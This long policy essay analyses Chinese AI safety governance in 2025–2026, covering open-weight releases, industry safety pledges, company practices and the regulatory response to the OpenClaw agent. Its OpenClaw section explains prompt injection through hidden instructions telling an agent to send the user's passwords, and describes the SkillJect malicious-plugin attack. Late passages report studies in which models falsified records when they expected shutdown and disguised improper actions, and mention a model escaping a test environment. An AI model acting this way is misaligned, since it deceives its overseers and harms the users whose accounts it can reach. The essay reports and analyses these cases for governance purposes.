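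The comparison with open-source software offers limited reassurance about misuse. Most users will install a repair after a volunteer finds a hole in a web browser. But if a volunteer finds that a model will help design malware and the developer publishes a safer version, the people who wanted the malware will keep the old one. Fu's argument is therefore strongest for accidental faults, which honest users want fixed, and Bengio's for deliberate misuse. Bengio does not oppose openness in general. Tse and colleagues point out that the international report he led found that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

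A more recent dispute is about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The main example cited for defenders is Hugging Face, a platform that used GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack could fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit group that rates companies' risk management, calls this overstated. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own computers, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same.

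Chinese companies release open models largely for commercial reasons. A free model can make an unknown laboratory famous, although the laboratory may lose money on it. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Moonshot staff told a visitor in May that their research team preferred open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese developers compete by offering efficient models that customers can easily adapt, but that the long-term profitability of this strategy is uncertain. If it proves unprofitable, some companies may close their best models for reasons unrelated to safety.

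The government also benefits from open releases. It made open source a priority in its 2021 five-year plan, and Xi called for more of it at the Shanghai conference, the day after Kimi K3 came out. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that this adoption puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may make people who build on it friendlier to China. He concludes that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 openly an unacceptable risk.

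Recent Chinese proposals fall between fully open and fully closed release of models. Under Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework, a developer could give access first to researchers, then to approved users, and publish the weights only if test results allow it. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy similarly requires separate approval for releasing weights. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs that the government is also moving towards a tiered system. When China introduced export controls on AI in autumn 2026, Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight release.

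Graded release would suit the government, which could keep the benefits of openness for most models while holding back a few. Its safety value depends on how much people can reduce the risk during the delay. A few weeks can give software companies time to fix the flaws a model can find. A delay does much less when a model could help someone make biological weapons, because societies can't quickly become less vulnerable to disease.

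### Thresholds as emergency preparedness

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, argue that if-then policies would fit the first two phases. They first published the argument in November 2025 and presented a revised version at a conference in June 2026.

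Zhang and colleagues note that the government already treats AI as a possible source of disaster. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's guide for AI emergencies uses the same four phases, but mostly for ordinary incidents. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with much worse events, which would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

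In the prevention phase, a developer would publish its thresholds and the safeguards it would add at each one. In the monitoring phase, it would test its models regularly to see how close they were to those thresholds, much as China's earthquake agency monitors for tremors.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require this through the filing that providers already make before launching a chatbot. A provider would submit its policy with its other documents and name several capability thresholds that its current model has not reached. It would also test the model for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. Their proposal is a more detailed version of Kwan Yee Ng's suggestion for the same filing, and it would run into the same shortage of expert evaluators.

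The paper acknowledges that thresholds work only for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that they depend on good tests and on companies keeping their word.

Companies' record on voluntary safety policies gives little reason to rely on their promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but by December 2025 eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management, including practice in nuclear power and aviation. Median scores were 16% to 21%, and some commitments had weakened over time.

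These failures matter more for emergencies than for ordinary risk management. A threshold doesn't restrict a company while its models are far below it. It becomes restrictive when a valuable model is about to cross it, but a company that set its own threshold can then raise it, and an emergency plan that the company can rewrite in the same way offers little protection.

Lawmakers can still build on voluntary policies. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Chinese regulators could impose a similar duty through the filing system. Lawmakers could also write the duty into national law, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Such a law could cover the internal models that the filing system misses.

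Open weights make even a binding threshold hard to enforce. In the response phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend that a company suspend access to a dangerous model, which Moonshot could not do with the open-weight Kimi K3. They also suggest that cloud providers cut off an AI system that is spreading by itself. That might stop a model running in a commercial data centre, but not one on a criminal group's own machines.

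## Industry alliances, company pledges and company practice

Chinese AI companies make joint pledges mainly through the AIIA, the state-backed industry alliance. These pledges ought to be harder to drop than thresholds a company sets for itself, because competitors make them too and a ministry is watching.

### How an industry alliance works

In China, an industry alliance (产业联盟) is a membership body that government agencies use to coordinate companies, universities and local governments. A government sponsor typically founds it, funds it and supervises its decisions, as Luong and Arnold explain in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021). Chinese officials had studied similar bodies in the United States, the European Union and Japan, but gave the state a larger role. By 2019 China had 190 AI alliances, twice as many as in 2017. Membership can bring financial benefits, as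 in Hangzhou, where a company must take part in the local technology alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies.

The NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the science ministry led the founding of the AIIA in October 2017 to help carry out the national AI plan that the State Council had issued that year. Companies made up 511 of the 567 members on the alliance's list in March 2020. But state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half the vice-chair seats, the top tier of membership, compared with 9% of ordinary memberships. The AIIA also helps distribute public money. A company that won its medical AI contest in 2018 received a cash prize, 6 million yuan in research subsidies and 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund.

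CAICT is the AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Because CAICT answers to MIIT, the ministry can pass a request to hundreds of companies through the alliance without issuing an order. A company can legally ignore the request, but it has a reason to comply because it may later want a subsidy or a test certificate from MIIT or CAICT.

Companies can also use the alliance to reach officials, through working groups that collect their views and publish white papers. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, describes how groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote a joint self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The companies involved had an early say in rules that would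 later bind them, and officials could find out what the industry would tolerate before drafting them.

The AIIA has a smaller counterpart on the CAC's side of the government. Gao reports in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that the Cyber Security Association of China founded a committee on AI security governance with 58 members, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The committee's first chairman was Lu Wei, deputy director of the CAC's emergency response team, CNCERT. It covers the security of large models, content, data, privacy and intellectual property. Its mission includes "industry self-discipline", but the AIIA organized the industry's first joint safety pledge.

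The two bodies duplicate each other much as the standards committees of the CAC and MIIT do. Large companies such as Alibaba and Huawei belong to both bodies, so they have two ways to reach officials and may receive two sets of requests.

### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The language model developers DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, but Moonshot did not. The other signatories were SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

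The AIIA's pledge resembles one that the British and South Korean governments arranged in Seoul seven months earlier. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the Seoul pledge's sixteen original signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with two American companies (MLex, 2025). The full text is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

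| Subject | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Seoul pledge, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (I) | Appoint a safety leader and a specialist team; manage risk through the whole life cycle | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| Thresholds (I) | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable; explain the choice and give examples |
| Open source (I) | Take "appropriate safety measures" | No specific promise |
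| Testing (II) | Attack the model before release or update to find its flaws; give priority to general abilities and fields such as health care and finance | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training; consider outside evaluations |
| Data (III) | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt operational data and control access | No specific promise |
| Infrastructure (IV) | Run regular penetration tests; prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders |
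| Openness (V) | Disclose safety measures and the model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework; share more detail with governments |
| Research (VI) | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Give priority to research on the risks to society |
| If safeguards fail | No promise | Do not develop or deploy the model |

*Roman numerals give the number of the Chinese commitment.*

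The Chinese pledge is more detailed than the Seoul pledge about data, infrastructure and open source, but much weaker on severe risks. A Seoul signatory must publish a framework with thresholds and must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below them. A Chinese "baseline" could in principle work like a threshold, but a signatory may keep it private, base it on ordinary faults and release a model that falls short of it.

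If a company found that its new model gave a novice real help with making a pathogen, and no available safeguard prevented this, the Seoul pledge would require it to hold the model back. The Chinese pledge would require it to have a safety team and tell the public about potential risks, but the company could then release the model without breaking any specific promise. A company following only the Chinese pledge might not discover the problem, since biological weapons are not among the pledge's priorities for testing.

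The Seoul pledge also has weaknesses. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do the company disproportionate harm.

Singer found some identical language in the Seoul and Chinese pledges and thinks the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese pledge may lack red lines because the government wanted to appear welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The mix of signatories may also explain the omission. A telephone company that mainly uses AI in its own services has little need for a threshold on biological weapons, and the AIIA wanted a text that all 17 signatories could accept.

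### The 2025 revision

On 26 July 2025 in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID presented a revised pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five commitments stayed almost the same. A new seventh commitment covers teaching the public about AI and international cooperation, such as sharing experience of assessing risks.

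The sixth commitment changed most. Companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But the drafters also removed the 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the closest the original came to addressing loss of control. CAICT presented the revision as an addition to the original, although it weakened the pledge on loss of control while strengthening it on misuse. The drafters may only have wanted to simplify a crowded paragraph, since they also cut bias and discrimination from it.

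Zhang and colleagues report that five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed the new version, but do not name them. Moonshot could be one. DeepSeek's absence from the second round, which AI Frontiers called conspicuous, may mean little, because research institutions launched the revision and DeepSeek's original pledge still stood. DeepSeek and other large signatories had also reportedly described that month how they were carrying out the first pledge.

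CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and tests to verify what they did. This could put some pressure on them to keep the pledge, but only if CAICT names the models it tests, which it has rarely done.

### What the companies have done

| Company | Chinese pledge, 2024 | Seoul pledge | Main public steps on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes, 2024 | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3; helped write a framework for open models |
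| MiniMax | Yes | Yes, 2025 | Contributed to a conference report on frontier safety |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Paid for an outside test; issued a release policy |
| ByteDance | Yes | No | Created a safety and alignment department |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Helped draft official frameworks and standards |
| Moonshot | No | No | Removed hacking data from a model's training |

The Seoul signatories were due to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit opened, too late to write a framework from scratch. Neither they nor Z.ai met the deadline. DeepSeek's risk policy and the open-weight framework that Z.ai helped write came out only in late 2026, long after the releases that made the two companies famous.

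**Safety results in model reports.** All 17 Chinese signatories promised to inform the public about their models' limits and risks, which is the easiest promise for an outsider to check. Their record looks poor by SemiAnalysis's count, although many of the models counted came out before the pledge. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with scores on two tests of hacking ability, CyberGym and ExploitBench. Defenders can use such scores to judge how dangerous a model could be, but the scores also advertise the model's skill, which gives a company a commercial reason to publish them. It doesn't have that reason to publish results on how easily users can get past its safeguards.

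According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has tested its own models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing the results. If so, it took frontier risk more seriously than its public documents suggested. But outsiders could not learn from the results or judge the quality of the tests until 2026, when DeepSeek commissioned a published assessment from Concordia AI. In October of that year, Concordia AI also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how it is scored instead of doing the task.

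Of the six companies, Alibaba and MiniMax have the least on public record about severe risks. Alibaba helps write TC260's frameworks and belongs to both industry bodies, so it knows what officials worry about, but this is weak evidence of what its engineers test before they release a Qwen model.

### Two ways to release a model that can hack

Z.ai and Moonshot both released models in 2026 with strong hacking skills, and dealt with the danger in nearly opposite ways.

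Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through further training that focused on three areas, including cybersecurity, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that at the launch on 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

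*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks. Before the tests were over, Z.ai announced how long the delay would last, which suggests that it had already decided on the release and was using the time to prepare. It did not publicly say what test result would have made it withhold the weights.

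Moonshot began with fewer precautions. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly evaluated the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Its custom licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with it, and some products to display its branding. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue and reputation but would not deter criminals from misusing the model.

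Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It had removed material related to hacking from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, AsiaOne reported.

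If the scores are shares of tasks completed, the filtered model failed twice as often (19% against 9.5%) but still succeeded about four times in five. It also did better than its predecessor, so removing the data slowed the growth of hacking ability in Moonshot's models but didn't reverse it, perhaps because a model good at ordinary programming can work out much of what was removed. Filtering has an advantage over Z.ai's approach because the reduction remains in the weights after people download them, although a skilled user could retrain the model on the missing material.

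Moonshot also stated a general aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is closer to a threshold than anything in the AIIA's pledge, even though Moonshot did not sign the original. But the limit rises whenever another developer builds a model that is better at hacking. Moonshot can then publish a more dangerous model and still keep to its aim, without anyone having to show that hospitals and power companies are better defended.

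### ByteDance's safety department

In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. It was the first separate department for safety and alignment at a Chinese frontier laboratory, according to the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. Other Chinese developers had mostly handled such work within their general security and compliance systems (Yang, 2026, *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*).

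The difference matters because a compliance office exists to get products past the regulator. Its staff know the content rules and usually get involved when the model is nearly finished. Yang reports that Yan Lin, who heads the new department, answers directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, who is also in charge of building the models. The department took over Seed's Responsible AI team and some of its chat team, so the change is partly a reorganisation of existing staff.

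The work of the new AI safety unit at ByteDance's Seed includes training models to follow human intentions, monitoring their behaviour and preventing them from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised them computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models and said it would seek independent testing, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

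The promise of computing power is the most valuable, if Seed keeps it, because testing a large model thoroughly is expensive and safety researchers often compete for machines with colleagues who are building products. Seed has not said whether the department can delay a release. A team that reports to the person responsible for shipping models will be able to raise concerns early, but it may find it hard to oppose a release.

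### Why companies put content first

Chinese companies have much stronger reasons to control political content than to test for frontier risks. A provider will have trouble launching a chatbot that fails the content tests, but it can launch on time without ever testing for biological weapons risks. The AIIA's pledge contains no penalty, deadline or complaints procedure. The first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, also concentrated on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

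Chinese regulators enforce even the binding AI rules in campaigns that are "selective and uneven", according to a Concordia AI finding cited in *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail. But the filing procedure comes before launch, so a company can't rely on the next campaign missing it.

A developer with ten safety engineers and a launch in two months could get its filing approved by having them work on refusals. Testing whether the model can help make a pathogen would not help with approval, and a bad result would give managers a reason to postpone while a rival that never ran the test launches first. A joint pledge is supposed to solve this problem, because no company falls behind if all of them test, but it works only if each company can see that the others are doing so.

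Staff from some of the signatories have contributed to a report that recommends such checks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) came out of a World Internet Conference project led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, CAICT and the Cyber Security Association. The report recommends verification that would let others check, compare and track safety commitments over time. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds before deployment for dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse. These are the two main things missing from the AIIA's pledge, but the contributors did not commit their employers to either.

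### Why some companies act anyway

Customers are one reason companies work on safety. Seed said it created its new department because safety and alignment now determine whether models can be deployed at scale. A bank that lets an agent move money needs to know the agent will stay within its permissions, so it will pay for better control. Some of that work should also reduce the risk of losing control of more capable systems. But the bank doesn't lose money if a stranger uses the model to plan a biological attack, so commercial demand is likely to do more to prevent agents from disobeying than to prevent other people from misusing models.

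Foreign rules also cover misuse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached. The code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that a developer that rejects it must show another way that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A Chinese company with large European sales would have to do much of this work for Europe, and could then use the results at home with little extra effort. A company that sells mainly in China faces less pressure to do this work.

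Companies may also expect Chinese law to catch up with their pledges. The AIIA's earlier pledge came before regulation, and the NDRC has promised faster legislation on AI. A developer that already has a testing team can influence the details of a future rule and will spend less to comply with it. The alliance has since gathered pledges on agents too, which may also indicate what regulators will require.

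These motives are hard to tell apart in the case of Moonshot's filtering. The week before the company announced it, the government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware, and restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. The proposal can't have been the original cause, because Moonshot had to remove the data before or during training, which takes longer than a week. The company may have expected the rules, or wanted to avoid another bad result like the one from the British and American institutes in July. It may also have meant what it said about not making the best hacking tools available to everyone.

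## One risk followed through the system: AI agents in 2026

Thirteen Chinese companies signed the AIIA's safety commitments on AI agents in early February 2026. Within weeks, the government's security agencies were warning about OpenClaw, a piece of agent software. By September, regulators, standards committees, universities and the AIIA had all worked on the risks of AI agents.

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. A chatbot can suggest a flight, while an agent can book it, pay for it and email the itinerary to a colleague. To do this, the agent needs access to the user's accounts, files and money, so a mistake can cause harm before the user notices it.

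### Why OpenClaw alarmed officials

OpenClaw is open-source software that people install on their own computer or a rented cloud server and connect to a language model. It spread so quickly in China that running a copy became known as "lobster farming", after the software's mascot.

In mid-March CNCERT, the emergency response team under the CAC, warned of four dangers with OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI. The agent could misinterpret a user's instructions, some versions had known flaws, some plugins were malicious, and attackers could use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page. For example, a page might contain an invisible line telling the agent to send the user's saved passwords to a stranger. If the user asks the agent to summarise that page, the language model receives the request and the page together as text, and may follow both the request and the hidden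 line.

Plugins can be even harder to check. SkillJect, an automated attack on coding agents, hides malicious code in a plugin's helper scripts and adds harmless-looking instructions that lead the agent to run them. It worked 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for cruder attempts, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* reports that researchers studying open-source agents had also found theft of login details and leaks of company data.

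None of these attacks requires a frontier model. They are mostly familiar security problems, made worse because so many ordinary people had given one program such broad permissions.

### From the first warning to a national framework

| 2026 | Action | What prompted it | What it could require | Whom it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | AIIA: agent pledge | Earlier work on agent safety | Only what companies agreed to | The 13 signatories |
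| 5 February | MIIT: vulnerability warning | Flaws in certain OpenClaw versions | Nothing | Users and system administrators |
| Mid-March | CNCERT: security notice | OpenClaw's spread and known attacks | Nothing | State media and users |
| A week later | State security ministry: user manual | OpenClaw's spread and fear of misinformation | Nothing | Social media and users |
| Spring | TC260: draft practice guide | The risks in the earlier warnings | Nothing; voluntary | Users and cloud providers |
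| Spring | AIIA: security tests | OpenClaw's use on cloud servers | Nothing; no power to compel | Cloud providers |
| Spring | TC260: 90-page report | Its priorities for the year | Nothing; proposes standards | The people who draft standards |
| 8 May | CAC, NDRC and MIIT: guidelines | Agents' autonomy and broad permissions | Filing, tests and recalls, once regulators apply them | Other regulators, testers and industry bodies |
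| 14 September | TC260: Framework 3.0 | AI's move from answering to acting | Nothing; voluntary | Regulators and companies that adopt it |

Concordia AI points out that the AIIA was already working on agent safety, partly through industry standards, before OpenClaw became popular, so the pledge was not a response to the software. MIIT's National Vulnerability Database then warned of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw, more than a month before CNCERT's notice.

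The Ministry of State Security then warned in its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users shared a *People's Daily* article about CNCERT's notice more than 100,000 times.

Three agencies had warned the public about the same program in less than two months, and none appears to have been in charge. Each emphasised a danger related to its own work, from software flaws to misinformation. The repeated warnings helped reach people who never read a vulnerability database, but companies had to reconcile several sets of official advice. CNCERT later made this easier by publishing separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers.

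TC260 turned the advice into a draft practice guide that spring. It covers installing, configuring, using and uninstalling OpenClaw, and choosing a cloud environment for it. Uninstalling needs its own instructions because deleting an agent doesn't necessarily cancel its access to the user's email or bank account.

Researchers did most of the technical repair work. CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing built a security auditing tool, and Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a five-layer security framework covering the software's life cycle. This division of labour was efficient, but it depended on OpenClaw being open source, which let outsiders inspect and fix the code without waiting for its makers.

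Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, also said that a well-built agent should be an "honest risk communicator" instead of a flashy program that can do everything.

### Why the industry alliance went to the cloud providers

The AIIA collected examples of good practice from cloud companies and tested the security of their services. Concordia AI describes cloud providers as the alliance's main means of influence.

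The choice makes sense because open-source software may have no Chinese developer for regulators to call in, and its users are too numerous to supervise one by one. A cloud company can give thousands of customers a patched version with safe settings and isolate each copy from the customer's other data. Several of the largest providers, including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, had also signed the AIIA's general safety pledge in 2024, so the alliance already had a working relationship with them.

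However, cloud providers can do little about copies of OpenClaw that run on people's own computers. They also earn money from every agent they host, so they have a reason to make OpenClaw safe enough to sell but little reason to discourage its use.

### TC260's report on agents

TC260's 90-page report covers agents in general. The committee divided an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, then identified 11 threats to these functions and ways to reduce each one. Most of the threats are present-day problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. But the recommended measures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms". AI Safety in China reads these as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

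The committee proposed eight new standards and prioritized six for the next one to two years. The first on the list is a basic security framework for agents. Others cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of applications by risk.

Before OpenClaw, standards bodies were already drafting a national standard on agent security and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. OpenClaw probably sped up this work more than it changed its direction. Concordia AI saw the report as a shift from ad hoc warnings to a more systematic approach. Concordia had just joined TC260's working group on AI safety, so this is partly an insider's view.

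### The May guidelines

On 8 May, three months after the first OpenClaw warning, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on agents. A CAC official explained them in *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). According to the news site Forkast, the CAC attributed privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and "loss of behavioral control" to agents' high autonomy and broad permissions.

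The three agencies also want more agents in use. The government's English summary on gov.cn lists 19 typical uses in fields from scientific research to social governance. The security provisions, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, are therefore conditions for rapid adoption.

The most original provision divides decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. For example, an agent that buys office supplies might leave any new credit agreement to the user, ask before placing an order, and compare prices freely. The agencies don't specify which actions belong in which group, so that will be left to companies or later standards.

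Users must also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This rule is difficult to apply to irreversible actions. A user can't take back a confidential file that an agent has already sent to a stranger, so the rule will work only if developers make agents get the user's approval before such actions.

Supervision depends on where people use the agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators decide which uses to permit, and may require filings, tests and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, they rely on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

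This division fits the OpenClaw case badly. Using OpenClaw to sort office email would fall into the lighter category, even if the agent could read every message and run any program on the computer. Those permissions are dangerous even though the setting looks harmless. The three kinds of decision could correct this if companies applied them strictly.

The guidelines are a policy document on what agencies should build and regulate. Companies will mostly acquire duties as regulators write specific rules or apply existing ones, so Forkast overstates the guidelines' force by calling them a regulation. The translated text also sets a goal of developing better tools to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, with no deadline or penalty. The Straits Times similarly overstated this by reporting that developers must improve these abilities.

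Other provisions rely on the industry. The agencies want companies to share early warnings about flaws in models, plugins and other components, and testers to accept one another's results. They also encourage industry bodies to run a voluntary credit system that would penalise companies for hiding defects. This could lead more companies to disclose defects, but those with serious defects to hide have a reason not to join.

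### How Framework 3.0 manages the risks of agents

In September TC260 gave agents their own appendix, an "Agentic AI risk management framework". It runs to nine pages in Chinese, more than the other two appendices combined. According to the preface, agents are getting new attention because AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who discussed the framework on state television, made the same point in China Daily and added that agents' actions in virtual space now have tangible effects in the real world.

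The method of Framework 3.0 has three steps: classify the risk, grade it, and choose technical and management measures to match. For agents, TC260 uses four classes:

- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals the agent's login details or impersonates it, or the owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands the request, strays from the task, or pursues a goal that an attacker has substituted.
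- **Use of tools.** An attacker takes over or corrupts a tool, or feeds false data into its replies. Too many requests can also overload it.
- **Memory.** The agent keeps information it should have deleted, remembers it wrongly, or stores false information planted by an attacker. Someone may also steal what it has stored.

The planning, memory and action classes all come from the spring report. Perception is no longer a separate class, perhaps because the committee now lists prompt injection among the flaws of models in general. Identity and permissions come first, which fits the experience with OpenClaw, since excessive access makes every other failure more harmful.

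The setting is one of the framework's three grading factors. Suppose one copy of an agent organises a student's notes and another pays a hospital's suppliers. A corrupted memory might cause the first to misplace an essay and the second to send money to a false account every month, so the hospital's agent belongs in a higher grade.

The hospital could, for example, let its agent pay only approved suppliers, require a person to confirm any change of bank details, check each plugin before installation, and keep a record of what the agent remembers and why. A monthly cap on payments would limit the damage if all of these failed. TC260 assigns separate responsibilities to developers, service providers and users, and gives separate guidance for building models and for deploying, running and using applications. This division is sensible because the hospital can restrict payments but can't repair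 a flaw in the underlying model.

Tang Ning of the cybersecurity industry alliance said industry groups could also send incident notices and other shared knowledge to security companies and organisations that buy AI, according to the state media outlet 央广网. A second hospital could then correct its settings before the same attack reached it.

### Would it work for a risk with no incident?

The existing system was well suited to handling OpenClaw's risks because the danger was visible, an agency already collected reports of software flaws, and users had good reason to install a patch.

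Some evidence suggests that Chinese institutions can also act before an incident. The agent pledge and the first work on agent standards came before the OpenClaw alarm. DigiChina's *Lexicon* records that CAICT was asking in December 2024 who would be responsible for AI systems' decisions, though it did not mention agents by name. CAICT also added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark five days after MIIT's first OpenClaw warning, so its engineers had almost certainly planned those tests before the warning. In September, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combined risks of AI and biology.

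These were mostly plans and warnings, however, and CAICT's method of ranking risks suggests why they might stay that way. Its researchers consider severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They gave data leaks by chatbots medium priority because the leaks are less severe but very likely. According to Concordia AI, they ranked loss of control lower, despite its very high severity, because they considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. A risk that has not yet caused an incident will usually score low on likelihood, even if the first incident could be very severe.

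Many Chinese experts also consider fears about runaway agents overstated, Geopolitechs reports. They argue that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can limit an agent's computing power and spending or switch it off. These protections would have prevented much of the harm OpenClaw could do, but the argument is weaker for an agent that hides what it is doing. In one Chinese study of ten frontier models, eight behaved improperly in more than 65% of tests that made misconduct the only way to finish a task. Some falsified records when they expected to be shut down. The researchers designed the tests to provoke this behaviour, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use, but the finding weakens the assumption that a person would know when to switch an agent off.

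A team led by Fudan University found that weaker agents caused harm mainly through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised improper actions as legitimate. If this pattern holds, responding to visible incidents will work less well as agents improve, because fewer failures will be visible.

That spring, an expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. The summer's incidents may have helped persuade them. The Hugging Face intrusion came in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the barriers of a British test environment in August, and TC260 covered such escapes in its framework weeks later. An incident abroad, or even in a laboratory, may therefore be enough to make a Chinese standards committee act.

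Biological weapons would be a harder case. A public warning helped OpenClaw's users protect themselves, but a public warning that a particular open model gives good advice on pathogens would also show criminals which one to download. Officials would need to learn of the danger privately and stop the release, because a recall under the May guidelines would come too late.

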